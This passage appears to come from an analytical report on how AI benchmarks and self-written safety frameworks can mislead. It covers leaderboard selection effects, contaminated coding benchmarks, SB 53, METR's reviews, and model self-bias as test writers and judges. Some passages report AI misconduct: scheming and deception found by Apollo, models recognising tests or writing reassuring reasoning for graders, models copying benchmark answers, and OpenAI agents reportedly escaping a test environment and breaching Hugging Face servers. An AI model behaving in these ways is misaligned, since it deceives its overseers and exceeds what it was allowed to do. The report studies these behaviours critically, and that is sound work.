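*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) audited the site using data on 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Some of the researchers came from universities and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, and several worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The researchers disclosed this interest and said the study began when Cohere noticed that one of its models appeared less often than its rivals' models.

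Developers could test unreleased models on the site under false names and did not have to publish the scores. From January to March 2025, the team collected random contests and worked out who owned these models. Meta had 27 on the main leaderboard in March, just before it launched Llama 4, and 16 more on a leaderboard for images. Google had 10, and the team found none from academic laboratories.

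Suppose that all 27 of Meta's versions were equally good. Each score is an estimate from a limited number of votes, so luck makes some too high and others too low. If the developer publishes only the highest, it will probably publish one of the luckiest. When the errors follow a normal distribution, the average excess is the standard deviation of the error multiplied by a number that depends on how many versions the developer tested:

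| Versions tested | Average excess of the best score, in standard deviations | In Arena points, if one standard deviation is 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 |

The 11-point figure comes from the team's own experiment, which had a margin of error of about 21 points either way, or roughly two standard deviations. A model that gained 22 points by luck would appear to beat an equally good rival 53% of the time. Users would barely notice such a difference in quality, but leaderboard scores are so close together that it can move a model up several places.

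In the experiment, the team submitted Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B twice without telling the site the entries were identical. They scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. The team also submitted two different versions of a larger model, both finalists in Cohere's internal selection. Those scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Some of that larger gap was probably due to users preferring one version.

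### How the leaderboard's operators replied

LMArena, the organisation behind the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It correctly pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical models overlapped, so their scores did not show a meaningful difference. But a leaderboard still ranks one above the other, and the developer can choose which one to publish.

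The two sides were far apart on the size of the effect. LMArena calculated that testing 50 versions would add about 11 points after 3,000 votes. A simulation by Singh and colleagues gave about 50 points for 20 versions. (A summary elsewhere in their paper gives about 100 points for only ten, which can't rest on the same assumptions, since fewer versions should produce a smaller gain.)

Most of the disagreement is about how much the versions' scores vary. By the method in the table, LMArena's estimate implies a standard deviation of about 5 points, roughly what chance alone would produce after 3,000 votes. The simulation's 50 points imply a standard deviation of about 27 points, enough to allow for real differences between versions. LMArena complained that the researchers had picked the variation arbitrarily. The researchers had not seen the scores of Meta's 27 versions, so their study can't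 show how much Meta gained.

LMArena also argued that if the versions differ, a good benchmark should help a developer find the best one. This defence is reasonable as long as the developer then sells that version. Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that the model on the leaderboard was the one available to customers.

LMArena's strongest argument was that the effect of a lucky early score shrinks as new votes arrive after the launch, because those votes have no bias in the model's favour. If a model starts 22 points too high and then collects nine times as many votes as it had in testing, the error falls to about 2 points. By then, however, the launch announcement and the news reports will have used the early score.

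In response to the study, LMArena promised that any score from a developer that had tested more than ten models in parallel would be marked "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes. A developer that tested exactly ten would avoid the label and still get about three-quarters of the gain from luck that testing 27 would bring. LMArena did not accept the study's main proposal, to publish every score, including those of versions the developer drops. Its policy was to publish results only for models the public can use.

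The researchers called private testing an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. LMArena replied that it had published its rules for unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as the site could handle. It said it had helped Cohere test nine since January 2025. But it also promised to state explicitly that developers may test several versions, which suggests that the old rules had left some developers unsure.

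### Who gets the questions?

Each contest also gives a developer information about what users ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the site's data and Google 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. LMArena objected that open models had received 40.9%, and that the researchers' lower figure left out models such as Llama. The paper's two categories add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure, so this part of the dispute is mostly about which models to call open.

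Part of the imbalance came from how often the site showed each model. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in 34% of contests, while no model from the start-up Reka ever exceeded 3.3%. LMArena said it showed the best models more often to make the site better for users. Developers that ran their own models for the site could also collect every question users put to those models, while developers that relied on another company to run their models could often get only 20% of the data.

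The site had also stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. Of the models it dropped without notice, 64% were open-weight or open-source. Dropping models affects the ranking as well as the supply of data, because the scoring method often has to compare two models through shared opponents. Once a model is dropped, its score depends on opponents that may also have been dropped.

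To measure how much Arena data helped, the researchers trained a model on mixtures containing different amounts of it. When its share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed questions graded by a model, with no human votes. The experiment shows that a developer could use Arena's questions to train for tests like Arena's, but not that OpenAI, Google or Meta did so.

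### Declaring a benchmark obsolete

By early 2026, SWE-bench Verified had become a standard part of model launches, but progress on it had slowed, with the record rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. In February, OpenAI said in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and it urged other developers to do the same.

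OpenAI re-examined 138 tasks that its o3 model could not solve consistently and found serious faults in about 82 of them (59.4%), even though the tasks had been screened in 2024. If no model could honestly pass those 82, the highest possible score would be about 84%, not far above the record.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one task, it recalled a detail that was not in the bug report and came from a later release of the software. With some prompting, GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce parts of the tasks or their solutions from memory. The projects and their fixes are public, so the models had very likely seen them in training.

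OpenAI's GPT-5 had set the 74.9% record, and Claude Opus 4.5 had scored the 80.9%. A company has an obvious motive to retire a test on which a competitor has overtaken it. The evidence holds up anyway, because OpenAI exposed its own model along with the others and published examples that anyone could check. Epoch AI, which sells no competing model, also labels the benchmark "Flawed" in its *SWE-bench Verified*.

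OpenAI recommended a harder test, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. Five months later, in July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the new benchmark's tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. A review that relied heavily on AI agents rejected 200 of the 731 public tasks, while human engineers rejected 249. Some tests were too strict, and others were loose enough to pass an incomplete fix. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models were copying answers from the projects' edit histories, according to The Decoder.

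OpenAI deserves credit for correcting itself publicly, but it had recommended SWE-Bench Pro to other developers before checking it as carefully as the benchmark it was abandoning. The episode also helps explain why standards committees hesitate to name particular benchmarks. The European quality management standard took about a year to go from public enquiry to legal effect. If a committee had named SWE-Bench Pro in a draft in February, the benchmark would have lost its main supporter, OpenAI, before the standard could take effect.

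### When a rival comes first

Developers don't seem to build tests only to flatter their own models, since competitors sometimes get the top score. In September 2025, OpenAI published GDPval, which tests models on realistic tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a legal document. Experts in each field wrote the tasks, and reviewers compared the models' work with that of human professionals. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came first, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.

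Amazon did something similar in December 2026 when it released Ergo, a model that anyone can download. Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85%, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). But Amazon was selling Ergo on price, and Ergo did the work for a tenth of the cost on the same test. Amazon is also a major investor in Anthropic, so losing to Claude was less awkward than losing to another competitor.

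Outsiders have sometimes confirmed the scores that developers report for their own models. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, reproduced OpenAI's SWE-Bench Pro scores for GPT-5.4 in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The benchmark turned out to be faulty, but OpenAI had reported its scores accurately.

These examples show that a developer can build a test without rigging it for its own model. They can't show how often developers do so, because a company can keep an embarrassing result on an internal test private. A developer can also choose when to use a test it has published. EconoTimes noted in October 2026 that OpenAI reported no GDPval result when it launched GPT-6 Astra. The omission may mean nothing, but OpenAI designed GDPval to measure economically useful work, and it defines artificial general intelligence in terms of such work.

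## What happens when the law lets developers set their own limits?

SB 53, the California law that Anthropic supported in 2025, requires the largest developers to write a safety framework, publish it and follow it. Each company decides which benchmarks to use and which scores should stop a release, and no American law specifies either. Scholars call this approach enforced self-regulation, because the company writes the rules and the state can punish it for breaking them. The EU's code of practice for the most advanced models works in a similar way.

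### What SB 53 requires

California's governor signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). A framework must explain how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what it does when a model reaches one, how it protects the model from theft and how it handles risks from using the model internally. The law defines catastrophic risk but doesn't specify how close a model may come to posing one or how to determine this. A developer could set a very high threshold and still comply, as long as it published the threshold and kept to it.

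Developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments before releasing a powerful new model, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. They must say how they use outside evaluators but don't have to use any, whereas the federal FRONTIER Act would require outside evaluation. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. Anthropic earned that much in about 75 minutes at the rate of revenue it reported in October 2025.

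When Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill, it wrote that the requirements "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". A critic could take this as an admission that the law would change little. Anthropic's answer was that competition could tempt developers to cut back their voluntary safety work, and a legal duty would stop them. The company also asked for two additions: more detail about developers' tests, and a power for regulators to update the rules. (The federal bill that it circulated 13 months later gave regulators little such power.)

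Developers were not the only influence on SB 53. The California Legislature's analysis names three advocacy groups as the bill's sponsors: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said the company had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.

A developer can still change its framework at any time, without permission or a waiting period. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Suppose a framework forbids release until outside experts have tried and failed to break a model's safeguards, and the experts succeed a week before the launch. The company could delete the promise, release the model and publish its reasons up to a month later, which would be embarrassing but probably wouldn't lead to a fine.

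### How Anthropic and OpenAI rewrote their limits

Both companies had published frameworks before any law required them, and both have revised them since.

| Date | Framework | Main provision or change |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic, version 1 | Promised to pause training if safety measures fell behind the model's capabilities, with an exception for extreme emergencies |
| December 2023 | OpenAI, first version | Barred the release of any model that still rated above "medium" risk after safeguards |
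| October 2024 | Anthropic, version 2 | Let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones |
| April 2025 | OpenAI, version 2 | Let the company adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, and stopped tracking persuasion as a main category of risk |
| May 2025 | Anthropic, version 2.2 | Narrowed the group of insiders against whom the company had to protect its models |
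| February 2026 | Anthropic, version 3 | Dropped the commitment to slow or stop on its own |

There is a reasonable argument for the clauses about competitors. If a rival has already released an equally dangerous model, a careful company that holds back will prevent little harm and may lose its influence over the industry. Both companies attached conditions to these clauses. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, publicly admit the adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic said it would acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act.

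But each company decides for itself whether a competitor's safeguards are good enough, usually without seeing them. Under these clauses, one careless developer could also give OpenAI a reason to relax its safeguards, and OpenAI's decision could then give Anthropic a reason to do the same.

Anthropic published version 2.2, which narrowed the security standard, on 14 May 2025. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it used that standard. The new text may have described a realistic standard better than the old one did, but the company still edited the requirement shortly before having to meet it.

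Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the largest change. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the company had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he wrote that the new policy's basic design principle is flexibility.

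Anthropic has a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to satisfy SB 53. Nathan Calvin of Encode called it a weaker supplement to the main policy, with no binding provisions on models the company uses internally. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports this criticism and Amodei's reply that the company needed flexibility. If California can enforce only the compliance document, Anthropic can make more ambitious promises in the main policy without risking a fine for breaking them. That would be a sensible legal precaution, but it would undercut the argument that SB 53 turns existing promises into binding ones.

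Vague wording can have the same effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work alone for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. A company that writes its own rule can leave it ambiguous, deliberately or not, and later decide what it means.

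### Testing until the model passes

Even a fixed threshold protects the public only if the tests show when a model has crossed it. Developers test many versions of a model during training and use the results to decide what to change. This is how they find and fix faults, but it also makes the final test result weaker evidence of whether the model has crossed the threshold.

Suppose a test catches a dangerous model nine times out of ten. If a developer makes ten versions, all of them dangerous, and their test results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The developer can then release that version and truthfully report that it passed a test with 90% sensitivity.

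Real training differs from this example because each version builds on what the developer learned from the last. That can make the final result stronger or weaker evidence. The model may pass because the developer removed the underlying fault, in which case the pass is genuine. But it may also pass because it learned to behave well only in situations like those in the test, or because it learned to recognise tests.

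Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found so much scheming and deception that it advised against releasing that version. Anthropic kept training the model and released a later version that Apollo had not tested. Anthropic expected that Apollo would have found the later version more reassuring, and may well have been right, but nobody outside the company had checked.

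Anthropic researchers answered the general criticism in 2025 by saying that they had mostly searched for new ways to make the model misbehave, so it had no fixed list of questions to learn. They added that they had not trained very hard against their own assessment, and that their confidence in the model's safety rested mainly on its limited abilities. The first point helps, but a developer that trains until its best search finds nothing still has a similar problem, because the model may have learned only to pass that search. The last point is less reassuring as new models become more capable.

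A developer could keep some tests out of training and use them only on the finished model, but even this works cleanly only once. If the model fails, the developer will try to fix it and run the tests again, and the tests will then be part of the training process.

Models that notice they are being tested make all of this harder. METR (2026), a non-profit evaluator, warned in March that such awareness might have weakened Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation of its case that models may notice testing more often than the company believes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, also pointed out that models' written reasoning had been exposed to grading during training. Developers read that reasoning to find out what a model is trying to do, but if the grading rewards reasoning that looks good, the model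 may learn to write reassuring reasoning whatever it intends.

### What METR found in 2026

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy replaced some fixed promises with regular risk reports. METR reviewed several parts of these reports and repeatedly agreed with the company's conclusion while rejecting much of the argument for it.

The pattern began in May with the February risk report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that its models would cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) criticised the staff survey behind this argument for its small sample and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the report.

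In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. The METR team's best guess was that the risk had been low in July, but it credited this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, the team also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

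Anthropic could have vetoed the October review but didn't, and it redacted nothing, which counts in its favour. However, the review was fairly light because the team worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report.

METR had far more access for the two documents it published on 5 November. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times that rate.

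The main measurement came from Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. METR guessed that AI's contribution to the research accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

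Readers can't check much of this. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could make the danger worse. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets, and only METR and Anthropic can judge whether each one was necessary.

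In its public risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reported that the private version put the company's central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but it didn't tell readers how close to two the estimate was or how uncertain it was.

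Those details mattered because Anthropic's policy contains an early-warning threshold for AI that accelerates research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had revised that threshold between its February and August reports. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that Anthropic had also kept its risk rating for automated research at "low" even though its best task-based tests could no longer distinguish between strong models.

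On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. The threshold covers acceleration that the company either observes or expects, and Anthropic said it was relying on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. It did not say that current models had reached the required level. The announcement did not commit the company to pausing, because version 3 had removed that kind of promise.

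### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

METR's work also depends on what a company's employees feel able to tell it. In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A week later the company said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

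Korbak gave a different account. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of the way he communicated with METR, but gave no further details. He said that talking to METR was his job.

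Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety before its near-term corporate interests. The letter warned that the affair had discouraged open disagreement about safety, and urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors work inside the company.

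OpenAI has not published the evidence from its investigation, so outsiders can't tell who is right. A company that gives an evaluator access still needs rules about what employees may share, and an employee can break those rules while doing otherwise valuable work. But if Korbak's account is accurate, OpenAI punished him for how he did a task it had assigned him, without explaining what he had done wrong. His former colleagues then wouldn't know which conversations with METR were safe. Some would tell METR less, and METR wouldn't know what they had left out.

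SB 53 might not help in such a case. It protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to act, but it does not list private evaluators such as METR.

### What happened when banks estimated their own risk

Banking regulators have longer experience of letting companies measure their own risk. A bank must fund part of its lending with capital, mostly its shareholders' money, so that it can absorb losses. Under the international rules known as Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, a bank could use its own models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default. The lower the estimate, the less capital the bank needed.

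Banks had a substantial incentive to estimate a low risk of default. Under the Basel formula for corporate loans, with standard assumptions about losses and loan length, a bank that lends €100 million needs about €7.4 million of capital if it estimates a 1% chance of default, and about €5.6 million if it estimates 0.5%.

In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2016), Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig used detailed records of German loans to study the results. Banks moved to the new system one portfolio at a time, so the economists could compare loans under the banks' own models with loans from the same period still under the older, simpler rules.

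They found the banks' estimates were too low by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Loans made under the model-based system defaulted more often and lost more money than the others, yet the banks held less capital against them. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests their loan officers knew about the extra risk the models missed. Large banks, which could afford to build models, expanded their lending by taking business from small ones.

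German supervisors had to approve banks' models before the banks could use them. California does not approve developers' safety frameworks, so AI developers have more freedom than the banks had. Researchers could also catch the banks' errors by counting defaults, which happen every year. Nobody can count AI catastrophes in the same way, so a developer that underestimates the risk of one might look right for years.

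International regulators responded in 2017 by agreeing on a floor. A bank can use its own models to calculate its risk-weighted assets, which determine how much capital it needs, but the total must be at least 72.5% of the figure under the standard rules. Banks can still use what they know about their borrowers, but regulators limit how much this can reduce their capital requirements. SB 53 has no equivalent floor.

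Aircraft certification shows a different weakness. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some of Boeing's employees check compliance on its behalf. Boeing added software to the 737 MAX that could push the plane's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Faulty readings led to two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would react to a malfunction within about four seconds. According to a 2020 report by the House of Representatives' transportation committee, one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and described the outcome as catastrophic. Four of the employees acting for the FAA knew of the result, and none told the agency. The FAA kept its formal authority throughout, but an international review found that it knew too little about the software to assess it independently.

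### The case for letting developers write the rules

Developers can change a framework in days, far faster than a standards body or legislature can act. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, listed persuasion as one of four main risks. Its second replaced persuasion with other priorities, including AI that improves itself. If California had written the 2023 list into law, developers might still have to test for a risk they consider less urgent, and the law might not cover newer dangers until it was amended.

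Developers also know more about their unreleased models than officials do. An official choosing a numerical limit for research acceleration today would have to rely heavily on Anthropic's data, as METR did.

A modest commitment that the law can enforce can be better than an ambitious voluntary one. Before SB 53, a developer that ignored its own framework risked only bad publicity. Now California can take it to court, and every developer above the size threshold has to publish a framework. Published frameworks and risk reports also give critics something specific to examine. METR could show that Anthropic's arguments were inadequate partly because Anthropic had written them down, invited a review and allowed the criticism to be published. Anthropic has also reported unfavorable news about itself, raising its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low" in August.

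Developers' speed and knowledge are good reasons to let them write the first version of a limit, but weaker reasons to let them loosen it on their own, because a developer under commercial pressure can relax a rule as quickly as it can improve one. California could keep most of the benefits by letting companies tighten their frameworks immediately but requiring notice before they loosen them. It could also set a minimum, as the bank regulators did, and adjust it as the evidence improves.

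## Are AI models fair when they write or mark their own tests?

A developer that sets its own safety limits also runs most of the tests that show whether a model has reached them. Developers now hand much of that work to AI models, often their own. A model can do three jobs in an evaluation:

- It can write the questions, which may then suit the model that wrote them.
- It can mark the answers as a model judge, and may be generous to its own.
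- It can write and repair the software that runs the test. A mistake there can change every score without altering a single question.

Developers have good reasons to use models for all three. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) points out that new models reach very high scores on a benchmark within months, while having people write a replacement is slow and expensive. For languages with little written material, it may not be feasible at all.

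The problem with marking is volume. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, Anthropic ran about 2,600 simulated sessions to look for bad behaviour and scored each on several dozen measures, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). At ten minutes a session, one person would need more than 430 hours just to read them. The test software also takes time, because testing an AI agent can require simulated computers, websites and users, which somebody has to fix when they break shortly before a release.

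### Every model came first on its own test

Self-bias is the tendency of a model to score better on tests it wrote or marked than on tests written or marked by others. Xu and colleagues measured it by rank:

self-bias = the model's average rank on its own test − its average rank on the other models' tests

First place counts as 1, so a negative number means that the model does better on its own test.

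Suppose models A, B and C each write and mark a test with ten questions. On its own test, A comes first on eight questions and second on two, for an average rank of 1.2. Its average rank is 1.8 on B's test and 1.6 on C's, or 1.7 across the two. A's self-bias is 1.2 − 1.7 = −0.5, meaning A ranks half a place higher on its own test than on its competitors' tests.

The real experiment compared Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. (Most of the researchers worked at Google.) The main task was translation into English from Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish. Each model wrote 200 texts in each language, all three models translated them, and the model that had written the texts marked every translation from 1 to 6. The researchers then turned the marks into ranks:

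| | Average rank on Gemini's test | On GPT-4.1's test | On Claude's test | Self-bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 | −0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 | −0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 | −0.55 |

Every model came first on its own test. Claude came last on the other two, so a buyer's choice would have depended on which test they read. The models showed self-bias in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language. The exception was Gemini on Kurdish, where self-bias was almost zero.

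The researchers chose these languages because the models translate common ones too well for any bias to show. Gemini gave its own Chinese-to-English translations an average of 6.000 out of 6 and its competitors' translations 5.998.

The formula's weakness is that it includes no neutral judgment of which model is best. Suppose that A's test is fair but B and C each favour themselves. A will rank lower on their tests than on its own, and the formula will make A look biased. Xu and colleagues accept that they measured relative self-preference, not how far each model's results were from the truth. Their figures show that the three models disagreed in their own favour, but not how much each contributed to the disagreement.

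### Marking caused more bias than writing

The team ran the experiment in two other ways to separate writing the test from marking it. In the first, the models wrote the texts and a scoring program called MetricX-QE marked the translations. Google built MetricX-QE, but it is separate from all three models. In the second, people wrote the texts and the models marked the translations.

| | Self-bias from writing only | From marking only | From doing both |
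|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.12 | −0.30 | −0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.24 | −0.44 | −0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4 | −0.09 | −0.30 | −0.55 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound, because models showed significantly more bias when they both wrote and marked the test than when they only wrote it. But Gemini and GPT-4.1 showed more bias when they only marked than when they did both. The researchers warn against comparing the marking-only figures directly with the others, because the texts were different. The results therefore show that marking adds to the bias from writing, but only Claude's suggest that doing both is worse than doing either alone. A developer that could bring in an outsider for only one of the jobs should probably choose the marking.

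The team traced much of the writing bias to a lack of variety. The instructions gave each model a topic, style and length for every text, but in Bemba and Aymara each model kept reusing its own stock phrases. Some texts broke down into repetition, including 22.3% of Gemini's and 5.8% of GPT-4.1's. One of Gemini's Aymara texts, about mobile phones, repeated a single word dozens of times. When Gemini translated the text, it dropped the repetition and produced a tidy sentence about "various other activities".

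Gemini removed the repetition from about 10% of its broken Aymara texts, compared with 6% for each of the other two models. That gave it a small advantage on its own test. But broken texts can't explain most of the bias, because GPT-4.1 produced far fewer of them than Gemini and had about twice the writing bias.

Choosing more varied texts reduced writing bias somewhat. All three models showed less of it with the 50 most varied of the 200 texts than with the 50 least varied. When the models also did the marking, the difference for GPT-4.1 was not statistically significant.

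Self-bias was much smaller when the models wrote in English, where their writing is more varied. For translation out of English, it stayed between −0.15 and 0.15. Xu and colleagues also tried open-ended questions like those on Chatbot Arena, and describe the self-bias on English and Korean questions as near zero. That description fits Gemini and Claude, but GPT-4.1's self-bias was about −0.21 in both languages, almost the same as its −0.22 in Bemba, so using a widely used language doesn't guarantee a fair test.

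The three models gave broadly similar rankings of three weaker models that anyone can download. Self-bias of this size matters little when one model is clearly better than another, but it can determine the order of close competitors, which are the comparisons buyers most need help with.

### When the answer key is wrong

A judge can mark a translation without an answer key, but a model that writes a mathematics test usually has to supply the answers too, and some of them will be wrong. In *SILENCER*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) studied such tests with seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

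They define self-bias as how much better a model does on its own test than on one written by people. Because the tests differ in difficulty, they divide the model's score on each test by the average score of a group of reference models. Suppose a model scores 77% on its own test, where the group averages 70%, and 60% on the human-written test, where the group also averages 60%. Its relative scores are 1.10 and 1.00, so its self-bias is 0.10. The seven models' self-bias averaged 0.10 in mathematics and 0.06 in language understanding.

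The team then estimated how much of this came from each of three causes. To study wrong answers, it kept the human-written questions but let the model write the answer key. To study style, it had the model rephrase the human-written questions. To study the choice of topics, it used the model's own questions and had another model, OpenAI's o3-mini, rephrase and answer them in place of people.

| Cause | Share in mathematics | Share in language understanding |
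|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in the key | 67% | 80% |
| Choice of topics | 18% | 11% |
| Writing style | 15% | 9% |

A wrong answer key can badly distort scores when the model that wrote it also takes the test, because models tend to repeat their mistakes. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and model A picks the right one 90% of the time while model B picks the wrong one 90% of the time. If B writes the key and then takes the test, its answer matches the key 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A's answer matches only 18% of the time (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9). B would therefore score far higher than A on this question, even though A is right far more often.

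Yuan and colleagues prove more generally that, averaged over a group of models, expected scores are at least as high when models are marked with their own answer keys as when they are marked with keys from randomly chosen members of the group.

Some models did worse on generated tests than on human-written ones, even compared with the reference group. DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-32B, for example, did so in both subjects. The team attributes this to human-written questions leaking into those models' training data and inflating their scores on the human tests. A statistical check for leakage flagged two of the seven models in mathematics and four in language understanding.

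This explanation is plausible, but the check doesn't fully establish it. The check predicts a model's score on the human-written test from its scores on generated ones, and treats a higher score than predicted as a sign of leakage. A model that scored unfairly low on the generated tests could look much the same. If the explanation is right, the human-written tests were an imperfect baseline, and the study understates self-bias for models that had seen the questions and overstates it for the others.

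### Mixing several models' tests

Silencer, the remedy that gives the paper its title, has several models build a test together:

1. The models pool their lists of topics.
2. They rephrase one another's questions.
3. Each model reconsiders its answer key after seeing the other models' answers.
4. The method combines the tests into one, taking more questions from those whose results agree best with the combined result.

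This cut the average self-bias from 0.11 to about 0.01 across three subjects and two ways of generating questions. The correlation between models' scores on the generated tests and their scores on the human-written ones rose from 0.66 to 0.83.

Mixing the tests produced most of the reduction in self-bias. In mathematics, with the better of the two ways of generating questions, self-bias started at 0.121. The first three steps together lowered it to 0.100. Mixing in equal shares lowered it to 0.022, and the weighting in the fourth step lowered it to 0.014. This makes sense because a model gains less from its own questions when other models wrote most of the test. The full method uses about 30% more computation, measured by the amount of text the models process and produce.

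A test can contain errors even if it is free of self-bias. After the models reconsidered their answer keys, about 11% of the answers were still wrong, down from 12%. This estimate also depends on a model, since o3-mini checked the answers.

### Why might a model prefer its own work?

A model may prefer its own work because the work is better. Xu and colleagues cite 2025 research that found some self-preference reflects genuine quality. A judge may also prefer text that is predictable to it. Language models work by predicting what comes next, so a model's own writing is close to what it would predict. Shared errors also cause self-preference, because a judge that has a fact wrong can't correct an answer with the same mistake.

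In 2024 Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could recognise their own writing more often than chance. When the researchers trained models to get better at this, the models' preference for their own work also grew. Hiding the name of the model that wrote an answer may therefore not prevent this bias, because the style can reveal the author.

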